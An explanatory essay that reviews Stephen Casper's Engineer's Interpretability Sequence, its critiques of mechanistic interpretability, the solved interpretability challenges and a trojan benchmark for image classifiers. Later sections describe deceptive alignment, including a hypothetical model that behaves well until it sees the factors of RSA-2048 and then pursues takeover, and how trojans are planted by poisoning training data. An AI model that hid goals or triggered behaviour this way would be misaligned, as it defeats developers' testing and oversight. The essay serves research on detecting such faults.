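# Stephen Casper's "Engineer's Interpretability Sequence" and its critique of mechanistic interpretability

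## What the sequence is and the standard it sets

*The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* is a series of essays by the computer scientist Stephen Casper about interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what goes on inside trained neural networks. Casper published the essays on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. He argues that interpretability research has grown fast but has produced very little that engineers can use to find and fix faults in real systems. He directs much of his criticism at mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour by working out the computations its internal parts perform.

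Casper began the series as a PhD student at MIT, where he worked on interpretability and on adversarial attacks (inputs built to make a model fail). He has since finished the doctorate and spent a research residency at the UK AI Security Institute, and Harvard Kennedy School now lists him as an assistant professor of public policy. He is a member of the field he criticises, and co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review of what the field had yet to solve, with researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

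Casper opened the series on 9 February 2023 with *The Engineer’s Interpretability Sequence (EIS) I*, where he announced twelve parts and promised a new one every day or so. He names *Toward Transparent AI* as a prequel. It is a 2022 survey by Räuker, Casper and others of more than 300 works on the inner structure of networks. The thesis of part I is that interpretability research is "not very productive and may be on course to stay this way", wording he admits is "intentionally baitey". He cites a database of 5,199 interpretability papers, so he did not mean that too few people were working on it.

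Parts II to IV discuss what interpretability is and the field at large. Parts V and VI cover the AI safety community's own work, and part VI contains the four criticisms of mechanistic interpretability. Part VII contains a challenge for mechanistic researchers, part VIII discusses deceptive alignment, and parts IX and X connect interpretability to related subjects, especially adversarial attacks. The original series ends with an agenda (XI) and a summary (XII). In May 2024, Casper added *EIS XIII*, labelled "Part 13 of 12", as a critical response to a new Anthropic paper. In part XIV, published on 11 October 2024, he asked whether mechanistic interpretability was about to become useful after all and proposed a five-tier scale of rigour.

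### The basic terms

A neural network that sorts photographs into categories consists of layers of neurons, small units that each add up weighted numbers from other units and pass on a single number, the neuron's activation. One neuron might have a high activation whenever the photograph contains a wheel. A circuit is a subset of neurons and connections that carries out one identifiable task. For example, a circuit for detecting cars might connect neurons for wheels, windows and headlights to a neuron for cars.

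Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* gives the usual reason for hoping that people can read such things from a network's internals. Nobody really knows how a trained network works, but anyone with the computer it runs on can see every neuron and connection. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) states the most ambitious version of the goal, which is a complete specification of the network's computation.

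Researchers have two common ways of guessing what a neuron does. They can collect dataset exemplars, the images in a dataset that activate the neuron most, or use feature visualisation, in which an algorithm adjusts an artificial image step by step to maximise the neuron's activation. If every exemplar shows a parked car, the neuron may be responding to wheels or to tarmac, and a visualisation full of circles would suggest wheels.

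Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, cat faces and car bonnets for instance, and this makes them hard to interpret one at a time. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to get round the problem. As Anthropic's researchers explain in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where they published the paper that provoked part XIII, the SAE approximates a model's activations *x* as a weighted sum of "feature directions". Leaving aside constant terms,

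*x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ,

where each *d* is a fixed direction and each *f* measures how active that feature is on the current input. A penalty during training pushes most of the *f* values to zero, so that only a few features out of a large pool account for any one input. One feature in the Anthropic paper has a label about advanced AI escaping control and threatening humanity.

A trojan, or backdoor, is a hidden behaviour that someone plants in a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A classifier might label every photograph correctly except those with a small yellow sticker in the corner, which it labels "ostrich". In deceptive alignment, a model behaves well during training and testing but has a goal that nobody planted and its developers did not intend. A bookkeeping system, for example, might keep accurate accounts during testing and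 divert money once it is in use. Casper treats detecting the two as closely related technical problems.

Black-box tools, such as running a thousand test photographs and counting the errors, use only a model's inputs and outputs. White-box tools also use the activations or weights, as when a researcher switches off ("ablates") the wheel neuron and watches what changes. Casper's case for looking inside starts from the limits of test sets. Any evaluation short of deployment is a proxy for how the system will perform. A test set may share the training data's biases, so a model can score well by relying on them. It also won't expose a trojan if none of its images contain the sticker.

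### Alice, Bob and the single curve

In *EIS II*, Casper uses a parable to argue that looking inside a model is not always the better course. It starts from a real event in 2015, when users found that a Google image-recognition service often labelled Black people as gorillas. In the parable, two researchers try to fix the fault. Alice, a very skilled mechanistic researcher, finds neurons and weights that seem to process human and gorilla faces, forms a detailed hypothesis and writes a paper with five types of evidence for it. But when a third researcher edits the model according to her hypothesis, it labels many gorillas as humans. Bob, who knows nothing about neural networks, looks at the training data, notices how few Black people it contains, and suggests retraining on more representative data. This mostly fixes the problem, without side effects.

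Casper concludes that researchers should judge all methods by the same standard. A difficult and publishable method deserves no more credit than an easy one that works as well. A second lesson is that Alice's five types of evidence did not reveal that her hypothesis was wrong, but the first attempt to use it did.

The parable is only an illustration, since Casper decides how it ends. A commenter pointed out that Google's actual remedy, still in place in 2018, was to stop the system from labelling anything a gorilla. This takes less work than either Alice's or Bob's remedy and removes the insult, but leaves the system unable to recognise gorillas. Whether it "works as well" as retraining depends on what the engineer needs the system for, which the rule does not address.

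Casper accepts that the word "interpretability" loses most of its importance if all methods are compared on one curve. He calls interpretability tools "entirely fungible" with other ways of describing, evaluating and debugging models. He counts a model's 85% accuracy on its data, a bias in the dataset and a circuit responsible for some behaviour as the same type of insight. In support, he cites Krishnan, who argued in 2020 that a focus on interpretability mistakes one possible solution for the problem itself. Readers found the definition very broad. One asked what alignment research would fall outside it, and Casper answered that not much would, apart from most work on specifying the right objective in the first place. The broad definition is useful because researchers who adopt it have to compare circuit analysis with looking at the training data.

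### Three kinds of evaluation

Part III is about the lack of a measure for comparison. Nobody knows in advance what a given neuron does, so researchers can't simply check an interpretation against a known answer. Casper proposes to call an interpretation good to the extent that it is useful, and he sorts researchers' evaluation methods into three kinds: intuition, weak or ad hoc tests, and tasks that matter to an engineer.

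Suppose a researcher claims that a certain neuron in a photograph classifier detects cars, and her only evidence is a feature visualisation with wheels and bonnets in it, or a page of exemplars that all show cars. Casper would say she has relied on intuition and treated a hypothesis as a conclusion. Morcos and Leavitt had made a similar complaint in 2020, arguing in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that reliance on intuition had in some cases already caused illusory progress. Casper also worries about incentives. When researchers reward explanations that feel right, they select for methods that explain simple mechanisms. When they show only their best examples, they select for methods that perform well in the best case, whereas safety work needs tools that perform well in the average or worst case.

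A weak test would be to run a thousand new photographs through the network and check whether the neuron activates more on those with cars. This test is scientific in a limited sense, because the claim could fail it. But photographs of cars usually contain roads, so a neuron that detects tarmac would pass too. The researcher also chose the test herself, and Casper objects that when researchers choose a different test for each paper, they can pick whichever favors their method. He includes his own work in this criticism, because a 2021 paper he co-wrote on clusters of neurons relied solely on proxy measures.

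For the third kind of evaluation she has to do something with the claim. Casper accepts three tasks.

1. **Predicting** how the system will handle inputs unlike its training data. From what feeds the neuron, she might predict that the network will label a tea trolley with large wheels as a car, and then show that it does.
2. **Controlling** the system by editing it. She might switch the neuron off and show that the network can no longer recognise cars, in ordinary photographs or in unfamiliar ones such as drawings, while it handles everything else as before.
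3. **Replacing** the system, or a part of it, with something simpler. She might write a short program that combines wheels, windows and headlights, and show that it does the same job as the original neurons.

Casper observes that the three exhaust the options: one can work with the inputs, work with the system, or get rid of the system.

He also wants the tool to be competitive, meaning at least as good at the task as the best other method, including methods that never look inside the model. The simpler or standard method in such a comparison is called the baseline. This is the harder half of the standard, and Casper omits it from his own worked example about a neuron for dogs, where he is satisfied once removing the neuron removes the ability. Read strictly, the standard would also require the car researcher to compare her edit with ordinary retraining that makes the network forget cars.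 If retraining worked as cleanly with less effort, her interpretation could be true and still have no value as a tool. Casper's standard measures whether an explanation is useful, which is slightly different from whether it is correct.

To assess the field, Casper searched for papers accepted at NeurIPS 2021, a leading AI conference, with "interpretability" in the title. He found four and judged that none tied its evaluation to anything of practical value. Four papers are far too few to judge a field by, and one was a theoretical work on a logical language for describing models, which was not intended to produce a tool. Choosing papers by a title search does make it harder to accuse him of picking his targets. He proposes shared benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing different tools, and he and several colleagues built one around trojans.

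### Must early science be useful?

The main objection to this standard is that young sciences rarely meet it. A commenter on part II gave the example of electric cars, which for a long time were worse than petrol cars in every respect except promise, and which people sensibly judged by a separate standard. Another commenter, responding to a different critique of the field, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, asked how Galileo could have justified astronomy by its practical uses, or how anyone could have listed the applications of electricity before knowing what it was. Even a sceptic who thought current work very far from useful, in the December 2023 dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, granted that methods can become useful by slowly growing more powerful.

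Casper wrote in part I that exploratory work is good and necessary, and in part VI that engineers do it all the time. But he asks researchers to label it as exploratory and to be able to explain how it might lead to practical methods. If that explanation depends on a step nobody is working on, perhaps somebody should work on it. He also says exploratory work should not take up most of the field's effort, which he thought it did in 2023.

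In a May 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, Casper gave three reasons for emphasising engineering. Powerful AI may arrive soon, in which case tools are needed soon. He also thought AI safety research had come to favour basic understanding too heavily, and he wanted a more even balance. Finally, applications show whether a field is making progress, which is unclear from exploration alone. Filan pressed him on whether a real science of deep learning might eventually prove useful. Casper did not argue against this in principle, but said that deep learning had advanced more by experiment than by theory, and that people had been making the same case for basic science since about 2017 without remarkable results.

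Six years is a short trial for a science, so that last point carries limited weight. The examples of Galileo and electricity are no stronger, since they come from a list of sciences that succeeded and don't show how often unpromising ones turn out well. Christopher Potts, a Stanford researcher, replied in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) that interpretability had already led to improvements. He cites Zeiler and Fergus, who in 2013 found a state-of-the-art image classifier using their own new method for attributing a network's outputs. He also cites the discovery of "induction heads", components that continue patterns from earlier in a text, which led to better designs for another family of models. These improvements are real, but they are gains in performance, and Casper was asking mainly for help in finding hidden faults.

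A later account by Neel Nanda, who works on mechanistic interpretability at Google DeepMind, supports his third reason, about signs of progress. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda recalls that his team spent the first half of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders against "pretty mediocre metrics", such as how well they reconstructed a model's activity, and he does not think he learned much in those months.

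Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, made the most careful version of the objection in the comments under Casper's opening post. He distinguished several reasons why useful tools might not exist yet. Researchers might have a clear plan and still be building the missing components, they might have only a rough sense that this sort of work has to help, or they might be in the field because it is interesting or carries status. The first reason would not have worried him much. The second worried him somewhat because it could misdirect a lot of effort, and he thought it was very common, though he would not call working on that basis a bad bet.

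Casper found the first reason plausible and asked whether anyone had written such a plan down. Nanda suggested Anthropic's work on superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, as a component researchers needed before they could understand circuits in language models. Greenblatt named the Alignment Research Center but regretted that it had published too little about its current plans for him to point to. Nobody in the exchange disputed that exploration may come first, but in February 2023 they could not produce a written account of how it would lead to working tools.

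## The four criticisms of mechanistic interpretability

In part VI, Casper aims his four criticisms at the study of circuits that developed around the online journal Distill in the late 2010s and continued at Anthropic, Redwood Research and other AI safety groups. He says these researchers show flattering examples, study toy tasks, rely on large amounts of expert labour and have not produced tools that compete with other methods. Not every criticism applies to every paper, but he thinks at least one applies to each paper on his list.

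Casper also calls the research valuable and says it shaped his own thinking. He grants that all of the papers make fairly compelling cases for their hypotheses, and he found two of them, on neurons that detect curves and on a small network that learned modular addition, thorough enough to leave little room for doubt. He doubts that explanations of this kind, reached in this way, will help an engineer, but for the most part he does not dispute the mechanisms they describe.

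### Cherry-picked examples

Casper's main example is *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article by Chris Olah and colleagues. Its cover shows clear, striking examples of the technique. Casper compares them with images from OpenAI Microscope, an online collection of such visualisations, and finds the Microscope images much harder to describe. He often works with the method and says the less clear images are typical. He objects when researchers build a whole argument from a series of chosen examples, though he doesn't mind an attractive first figure and admits to using them in his own papers.

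The comparison is imperfect. Olah and colleagues studied the GoogLeNet network, whereas Casper took his ordinary images from a later network, Inception-v4, so some of the difference may come from the network. The 2017 article also has an appendix with visualisations of every channel (a set of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different parts of the picture), and Olah and colleagues say in the article's captions where they hand-picked images.

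An experiment gives better evidence than a comparison by eye. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) measured how well pictures help people predict what a network will respond to. Participants saw reference images for one channel of GoogLeNet, either visualisations made by Olah's method or natural photographs that strongly activated the channel. The researchers included the photographs only as a baseline. Participants then chose which of two new photographs would also activate the channel strongly, so guessing would give 50%. In an experiment with 10 people, participants were right 82% of the time with visualisations and 92% with photographs, and they answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. In a second experiment with 23 people, the researchers sometimes showed only one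 reference image, and the scores fell to 65% and 73%.

Casper cites this result when he asks why researchers shouldn't just use dataset examples. The result illustrates his rule about comparing all methods on one curve, but it gives weaker support to the charge of cherry-picking. Borowski and colleagues also compared channels hand-picked as easy to interpret with channels chosen at random, and found no significant difference in how well people predicted them. The study had ten participants, too few to rule out a modest difference.

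A commenter replied that Olah and colleagues had already explained why dataset examples are not enough. The examples mix what activates a neuron with what merely appears alongside it, as in the photographs of parked cars on tarmac. An image generated from scratch to activate the neuron would be less likely to include the tarmac. In one case from Olah and colleagues' article, a simple visualisation suggested that a neuron responded to the tops of dogs' heads. More varied visualisations suggested that it responded to the texture of fur, which was broadly consistent with the dataset examples, since they included a spoon that looked like dog fur. Borowski's task does not measure this advantage, because a person who mistakes a correlate for the cause will usually still choose the right photograph. Casper accepted that visualisation can add to examples, and said he had never heard anyone claim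 it was simply better. He still thought researchers would have done much better with more task-based testing and less intuition.

Dataset examples can also mislead. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) collected the sentences that most activated a neuron in the final layer of the language model BERT. The neuron seemed to encode one simple concept, but sentences from other datasets suggested a second and then a third. Casper cites this "interpretability illusion" to challenge Olah and colleagues' description of a neuron as responding to cats, foxes and cars. He calls the description a great hypothesis, but a few chosen images can't show that it is complete.

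The charge is strongest against circuits. A large network contains an enormous number of possible subnetworks, and a researcher who looks through many of them will find some that fit a neat explanation by chance. Statisticians call the same problem p-hacking, where a researcher runs many tests and reports the ones that succeed. Casper makes this complaint about *Zoom In* (Olah et al., 2020), which presented several circuits, including one for detecting curves. He adds that later papers established the curve detectors properly, so researchers can fix the problem with more work.

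### Toy tasks

Detecting curves is a very simple task, and Casper thinks the field's other successes involve tasks that are just as simple. He argues that mechanistic researchers choose tasks, such as modular addition, for which a person can easily write down a procedure. In his view, nobody should use deep learning on a problem that a simple program solves, because neural networks are for problems we can't program. He concludes that serious failures in advanced systems will not come from trivial mechanisms, and that explaining trivial mechanisms won't prepare anyone to find those failures.

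The last step does not follow. A network can do something nobody could program and still have parts that do simple things. GoogLeNet, for example, detects curves on the way to recognising objects. Some dangerous faults are also simple to state. "If there is a yellow sticker, answer ostrich" is a one-line program, and it is the type of fault Casper wants tools to find.

A narrower version of the argument holds. The researchers in these studies had a good idea of the mechanism before they started, whereas an engineer looking for an unknown fault does not. They also gave no reasons for choosing their tasks. Casper asked one researcher why a study of how a language model chooses between "a" and "an" had not used "this" and "that", or any number of other simple things. If people try several tasks and write up the one that works, their success is weak evidence of how the method would do on a task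 somebody else picked.

One commenter defended toy problems by pointing out that solving them has often led to theories that help with real ones. Casper agreed, but replied that toy work should at some point lead to competitive engineering. Another commenter later argued that toy problems are easy to iterate on and let researchers isolate one difficulty at a time.

Small models can also be hard to explain. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) published *AlgZoo*, a collection of models with fewer than 1,500 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) that nobody has fully interpreted. ARC sets a demanding standard for explanations. An explanation must provide a way to estimate the model's average error from its mechanism, and ARC compares that estimate with what one would learn by running the model on samples. Researchers who accept this standard have a good reason to study toy models for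 longer, but it also makes the gap between toy models and large language models look greater.

### Hypotheses as programs

Casper bases his criticism about scaling on an argument from *EIS V Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research*. He divides mechanistic work into forming a hypothesis about what a network computes and testing that hypothesis. He thinks the testing may be manageable, and he is enthusiastic about a method called causal scrubbing. Researchers using it replace parts of a network's activity with activity from other inputs that the hypothesis treats as equivalent. If the hypothesis is right, the output should hardly change.

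Forming the hypothesis is the hard part. A mechanistic hypothesis is in effect a program that does what the network does. Working it out from the network's inputs and outputs is program synthesis, which means constructing a program from a description of its behaviour. Working it out from the weights is closer to translating code from one programming language into another. Computer scientists have studied both problems for decades, but program synthesis does not currently scale to large problems, and they can only partly automate translation between Python and Java, even though people can read both languages. Casper expects networks to be even harder.

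On toy tasks a person can supply the program by hand, so the difficulty doesn't come up. Casper concluded that automating the generation of hypotheses was the only kind of mechanistic work the safety community should prioritise. He pointed to methods developed outside that community for extracting decision trees from networks and for distilling networks into short programs, and thought some of them were ahead of the safety researchers on their own goals. He conceded that these methods had not scaled or found many practical uses either. His recommendation is awkward because he is asking the field to concentrate on a problem he describes as very hard and unsolved.

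He also warned against an easy form of automation in which researchers delete parts of a network and call whatever still does the task a circuit. Ramanujan and others showed in 2020 that one can "train" a network with random weights by deleting the weights that hurt its performance. A subnetwork that performs a task on its own may therefore not perform that task inside the full network. When a commenter asked why these subnetworks should not generalise to new inputs, Casper agreed that they might, and maintained only that they may behave differently inside the full network.

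One reply to part V was that mechanistic work might require program synthesis, but that this was "far from obvious". Casper himself says that merely decent hypotheses may be enough for some purposes, such as flagging unusual behaviour, and that these could be much easier to produce than a full program.

A commenter on part VI thought full automation was too high a bar. He proposed that human labour should grow much more slowly than the network, for instance with the logarithm of its size. A network with a hundred billion parameters would then need about 38% more labour than one with a hundred million, rather than the thousand times as much it would need if labour grew in proportion to size. This is a better target than Casper's, since it leaves people to do the parts they are good at. But no one in the discussion had a method that met it, and the papers Casper criticised relied on experts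 studying small mechanisms by hand.

### Competitive tools and verification

The fourth criticism is that mechanistic interpretability has not given engineers competitive tools for real problems. Casper asks readers how impressed they would be if researchers had achieved certain practical results by studying circuits, then reveals that people using other methods have already achieved them. He thinks the mechanistic paper that came closest to a useful result was a 2022 study of how a language model picks the right name to complete a sentence. Switching off the circuit found in the study damaged the model's performance on the task, though some of the ability remained. Casper wanted to see more tests like this on harder problems, such as debugging models or implanting backdoors.

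The charge was a fair description of the field in early 2023, and nobody in the comments produced a counterexample. Casper also suggests that current mechanistic methods may be ill-equipped to produce competitive tools. The evidence for that is weaker, partly because of his own complaint about toy tasks. If researchers have mostly avoided practical problems, their lack of practical results doesn't show that their methods would fail on such problems. Casper presents this only as a possibility and says he would welcome being proven wrong.

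Some researchers hope to use mechanistic interpretability for verification, which means arguing that a model will always or never do a certain thing. Casper doubts that this will work. Researchers have long tried to give formal guarantees about neural networks, but their methods have not become standard engineering tools. Networks also behave in unexpected ways after tiny changes to the input, often too small for a person to see. A claim that a model never does something has to cover all of those inputs. An explanation that is right about most of a model's behaviour can therefore help an engineer find a fault and still fall far short of verification.

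### Existing work under new names

In part V, Casper also accuses AI safety researchers of isolating themselves from the rest of the field. He had often heard people advise newcomers to start projects instead of reading the literature. His main example is neurons that respond to several unrelated things, which safety researchers call "polysemantic" and explain by superposition. But Bengio and others had described the "entanglement" of concepts across neurons in 2012, and a sizeable literature on "disentanglement" followed. Casper says Olah and colleagues barely engaged with it in 2017 and 2020, although he found later work from Anthropic more thorough. He thought two groups were now working on the same problems under different names.

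Several commenters objected. One said that communities often approach the same topic in different words, and that reinventing ideas and starting from scratch can help a field progress. He also argued that publishing on the same idea is very different from doing the same technical work, and that Casper needed to show cases where someone had presented an existing result as new. On program synthesis, he pointed out that Olah and Nanda had both written about a similar comparison, between mechanistic interpretability and reverse engineering compiled software. Casper replied that they had drawn an analogy but had not produced methods from it. He agreed that duplication is not necessarily bad, but said the terminology had confused and limited him.

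The commenter's demand for specific cases was reasonable, and Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) later supplied one in *Mechanistic?*, a history of the field. They describe how mechanistic interpretability began in computer vision and moved to language models in 2021 without engaging with the researchers who already studied them. Their example is activation patching, in which a researcher copies part of a network's activity from one run into another to see what changes. Nanda credited the technique to a 2022 paper in his popular guide to the field, but two groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020. Saphra and Wiegreffe also collect complaints from academics about reinvented methods and missing baselines.

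Saphra and Wiegreffe agree with Casper about the isolation, but they also credit the mechanistic community with making interpretability popular. They saw the groups drawing closer, and this has continued. BlackboxNLP, a workshop the older community founded in 2018, devoted its 2025 shared task to comparing mechanistic methods, though *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) still describes measuring progress as challenging. The isolation probably slowed the field and deprived it of some good baselines, but it has little bearing on whether the methods work.

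### Two challenges and their solutions

In part VII, Casper gave mechanistic researchers a chance to answer him. He made up two secret rules for labelling data, trained a small network on each, and asked people to recover the rules by studying the networks. The tasks were still toy problems, but the people solving them had not chosen them. He and Nanda put up $1,500 for charity. By late May 2023, about three months later, Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn had solved the first task and part of the second.

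The first network classified images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, into two classes, 0 and 1. Its labels matched those given by the secret rule on about 96% of test images. Casper supplied a picture of a handwritten "1" as a hint. In *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn (2023) describe how they worked out the rule.

1. They looked at the layer just before the output, which has 200 neurons, and used principal component analysis to plot its activity in two dimensions. The images formed a V, with class 0 at the corner and class 1 along the two arms.
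2. They made feature visualisations of all 200 neurons. Many looked like a "1", and many others looked like a negative of it. The "1" neurons were active along one arm and the negative ones along the other.
3. They placed the hint image on the plot and found it at the far end of one arm. When they inverted its colours, the new image lined up with the other arm.
4. By trial and error they found a score that separated the classes. The network answered 1 for images very similar to the hint or very similar to its negative, and 0 for those in between.

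Write *x* for the brightness of a pixel in the image and *c* for the same pixel in the hint, both from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Their score is the sum of *x*(*c* − ½) over all pixels. Casper's secret rule used the distance between the images, which is the sum of |*x* − *c*|, and gave label 1 to small and large distances and 0 to medium ones. The two rules look different, but wherever the hint is purely black or white,

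|*x* − *c*| = *c* − 2*x*(*c* − ½).

The distance is therefore a constant minus twice the score, so a middle range of distances corresponds to a middle range of scores. Handwritten digits have some grey pixels, so the match is close but not exact. The recovered rule agreed with the network on 96.2% of images.

They then tested the mechanism. They first set the detector neurons to zero, but this failed because the neurons for the negative image normally have values below zero, so zeroing them made the network put almost everything in class 1. They set each neuron to its lowest observed value instead. Removing the 31 neurons for the negative this way reduced the network to chance on images resembling the negative and barely affected its performance on those resembling the "1". Removing the 48 neurons for the "1" had the opposite effect. The other 121 neurons did nothing useful. Under causal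 scrubbing, 93–94% of the network's labels stayed the same.

In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Casper called Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's work a clear win. For one small network, it answers the complaint about hand-picked tasks. They relied partly on feature visualisation, which Casper had used as his example of cherry-picking, but they visualised every neuron and then tested what they saw. Their explanation leaves about 6% of the labels unaccounted for, which a verifier could not ignore.

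The second network was a one-layer transformer, a very small version of the kind of network behind language models. It took two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and returned 0 or 1 according to Casper's rule, an arbitrary mixture of powers, square roots and remainders. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found that the network had mostly memorized the pattern of answers. In their simplified account, it has two tables of scores for each input number. It adds the numbers' scores from one pair of tables, does the same with the other pair, and returns 1 only if both totals pass their thresholds. This account matches the full network on 91.5% of inputs. They could not recover Casper's formula, and argued that nobody could read it off the weights because the network had never learned it.

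Casper accepted this solution "with an asterisk". He took it as evidence against the idea that networks are secretly running neat programs, and said that understanding a network might not teach us much about its subject matter. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn did not consider this a loss, because they wanted to know what the model was doing and the original formula would not have helped them predict that. Their argument is the better one if the goal is to find faults in a model. The result also fits poorly with part V, where Casper compared interpretation to translating a network into a program. This network had a short description, but it consisted mainly of tables. *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)* offers another analysis of the same transformer, and Casper remarked that the two analyses gave fairly different pictures of the same process.

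The solutions do much less to answer his other criticisms. Each took two experienced researchers about 24 working hours, plus a couple of days of further tests and writing, even though the networks were tiny by modern standards. One person, helped by the hint that Casper came to regret giving, found the first rule by playing with the model, without any mechanistic interpretability. The mechanistic analysis therefore had no advantage over a simpler method as a way of finding that rule. Casper described both challenges as "completely toy" and said that future ones should not be. He announced a new competition in which people would look for trojans in an image classifier using any method.

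## Trojans and audits as tests for hidden goals

Casper's interest in trojans comes partly from an argument in *EIS VIII*, the part of the sequence on deceptive alignment. He starts from a 2019 definition by Hubinger and others, which has three conditions. The model must have an objective that extends beyond the next update to its weights, it must understand that training is selecting it for a different objective, and it must expect modification if it shows its own. Such a model has a reason to behave well until the threat has passed. The definition suggests ways to prevent the problem, since developers can try to build systems that fail one of the conditions. Casper thinks it matters less once prevention has failed and an engineer has a finished model to debug. From that engineer's point of view, the argument goes like this:

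1. A deceptively aligned model misbehaves on inputs that its developers are unlikely to find during training and testing.
2. Other faults can be just as well hidden without meeting the three conditions. Casper treats all of them as insidious misalignment.
3. A trojan is hidden behind its trigger in the same way.
4. Looking for trojans is therefore good practice for looking for deceptive alignment, and a fair test of the tools, although the two problems are not identical.

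Casper uses an extreme case from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. A model with the goal of taking over the world can't tell whether it is still in training, so it picks a puzzle such as factoring RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody at the time knew how to factor, and behaves well until it sees the factors. The model can check them with one multiplication, but no tester can supply them, so ordinary testing will never reveal the plan. Casper suggests that engineers could instead interfere with the model's internal activity to make it "hallucinate" the trigger. He expects this kind of hidden change in behavior to depend on a good amount of internal circuitry, which engineers could disturb.

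This is a reason to use white-box tools, but not mechanistic interpretability in particular. An engineer can disturb a network's activity and watch the output without knowing what any circuit computes. Casper doubts that mechanistic interpretability is either necessary or sufficient for fixing insidious misalignment. He gives little direct argument for this in part VIII, and mostly observes that safety researchers were already moving towards uses of model internals that don't need a person to interpret them.

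### Where the comparison breaks down

Charlie Steiner, a commenter, agreed that deception resembles a trojan when a model acts one way until it sees something very specific and then acts quite differently. But he argued that most methods for detecting trojans would fail to detect even that kind of deception.

Steiner's most damaging point was that researchers may not know what to look for when they suspect deception. With a suspected trojan in an image classifier, they can go through the labels, such as "ostrich", and search for inputs that produce each one, but there is no such list for deception. Steiner thought the best option might be to look for anything that makes a model suddenly start gathering resources. Casper, replying as scasper, agreed that knowing what deception looks like might be the most important part of combating it, but he saw this mainly as a problem of specifying what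 we want from a model, separate from what diagnostic tools can do. This is a large concession, because it means a tool could pass every trojan test and still be of no use to someone who doesn't know which behaviour to look for.

A deceptive model may also have no particular trigger. Steiner described one that cares only about how people judge its actions. It is helpful when that is the best way to manage people and harmful when harm works better, with no sudden change inside it. This is a good example of the kind of case Casper had earlier asked a commenter for, in which deception is quite unlike a trojan. Casper strongly agreed with Steiner and edited the post to say that most trojan research studies models that misbehave as soon as the trigger appears, whereas a model might seek power slowly. He suggested that researchers try planting trojans with subtler effects.

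Steiner also thought planted trojans might be too easy to find. Most people plant them by poisoning the training data, and the resulting features can have different statistics from the ones the network normally uses. Deception is expected to arise from a model's normal reasoning, so it may not stand out in this way. Casper agreed. Part VIII already cites a 2022 experiment in which Wenger and others planted trojans by relabelling photographs that already contained a certain object, instead of pasting a trigger into them. Several trojan detectors failed on these trojans. Another approach is to train many models with and without trojans and teach a classifier to tell them apart. Steiner said this works well for trojans but much less well for faults that arise on their own, and that it is very expensive for large models. Casper agreed that it would be difficult to scale.

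Steiner objected that Casper's definition was too broad, because an AI might suddenly change its behaviour for a good reason, such as detecting an asteroid on course for the earth. Casper replied that his definition covers only behaviour we don't want. This answers the objection to the definition, but a tool that looks for sudden changes would still flag the AI's response to the asteroid, and an engineer would have to decide whether to believe the alarm.

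After these concessions, trojans test the narrower ability to find a trigger when one knows what behaviour it causes. A tool that can't do this probably won't find a better-hidden trigger. But a tool designed to recognise deceptive reasoning directly could fail the test and still be valuable.

### Twelve planted trojans

Part III had called for shared benchmarks, and Casper and his colleagues released one the same month. They first titled the paper *Benchmarking Interpretability Tools for Deep Neural Networks*, then revised it and renamed it *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023). They planted 12 trojans, four of each of three types, in ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories.

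| Type | What sets it off | Example | How often the four worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A small picture pasted into the photograph | A smiley face makes the network answer "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| Style | The whole photograph redrawn in a certain texture | Elephant skin makes it answer "ice cream" | 82–100% |
| Natural feature | An object that was already in the photograph | A fork makes it answer "cicada" | 31–43% |

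Half of the patch and style trojans worked on any photograph, and the other half only on photographs of a particular subject. For example, a green star made the network answer "orangutan" only if the photograph showed a wallet. The researchers planted the trojans by altering a few of the training images, about one in 3,000 for each patch or style trojan and one in 1,500 for each natural-feature trojan, and then training the network for two more passes through the data. The network's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 2.9 percentage points. Because the researchers knew the triggers, they could check whether each interpretation was correct.

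### Saliency maps

The first tools they tested produce saliency maps, also called feature attributions. These maps mark the parts of one input that most influenced the network's answer, often as a heat map over the picture. Casper criticises these methods in *EIS IV*. Hundreds of papers have proposed or studied them, and he thinks researchers too often just look at the maps and declare success. He reproduces a 2018 comparison in which some maps miss the important objects and the rest look little better than the output of an edge detector, which outlines the objects in a picture without using any information about the network.

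Casper and his colleagues gave a trojaned network images containing a patch trigger and tested whether 16 standard saliency methods would mark the patch. They scored each map by its average error per pixel, |*a* − *m*|, where *a* is the map's value (from −1 to 1) and *m* is 1 on the trigger and 0 elsewhere. Most methods had lower error than an edge detector most of the time, but all except one almost always had higher error than a blank map. The exception was Zeiler and Fergus's 2013 method, from work that Potts cites as an early success for interpretability.

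A map can lose to a blank one and still show a person where the trigger is. The benchmark's patches measure 64 by 64 pixels in a 224 by 224 picture, or about 8% of the area, so a blank map has an average error of only 0.08. A map that marked such a trigger perfectly would lose to the blank one if its values elsewhere averaged more than about 0.09 in absolute value. Casper admits that a map can be informative without beating the blank one, but adds that marking a single pixel of the trigger and nothing else would beat it.

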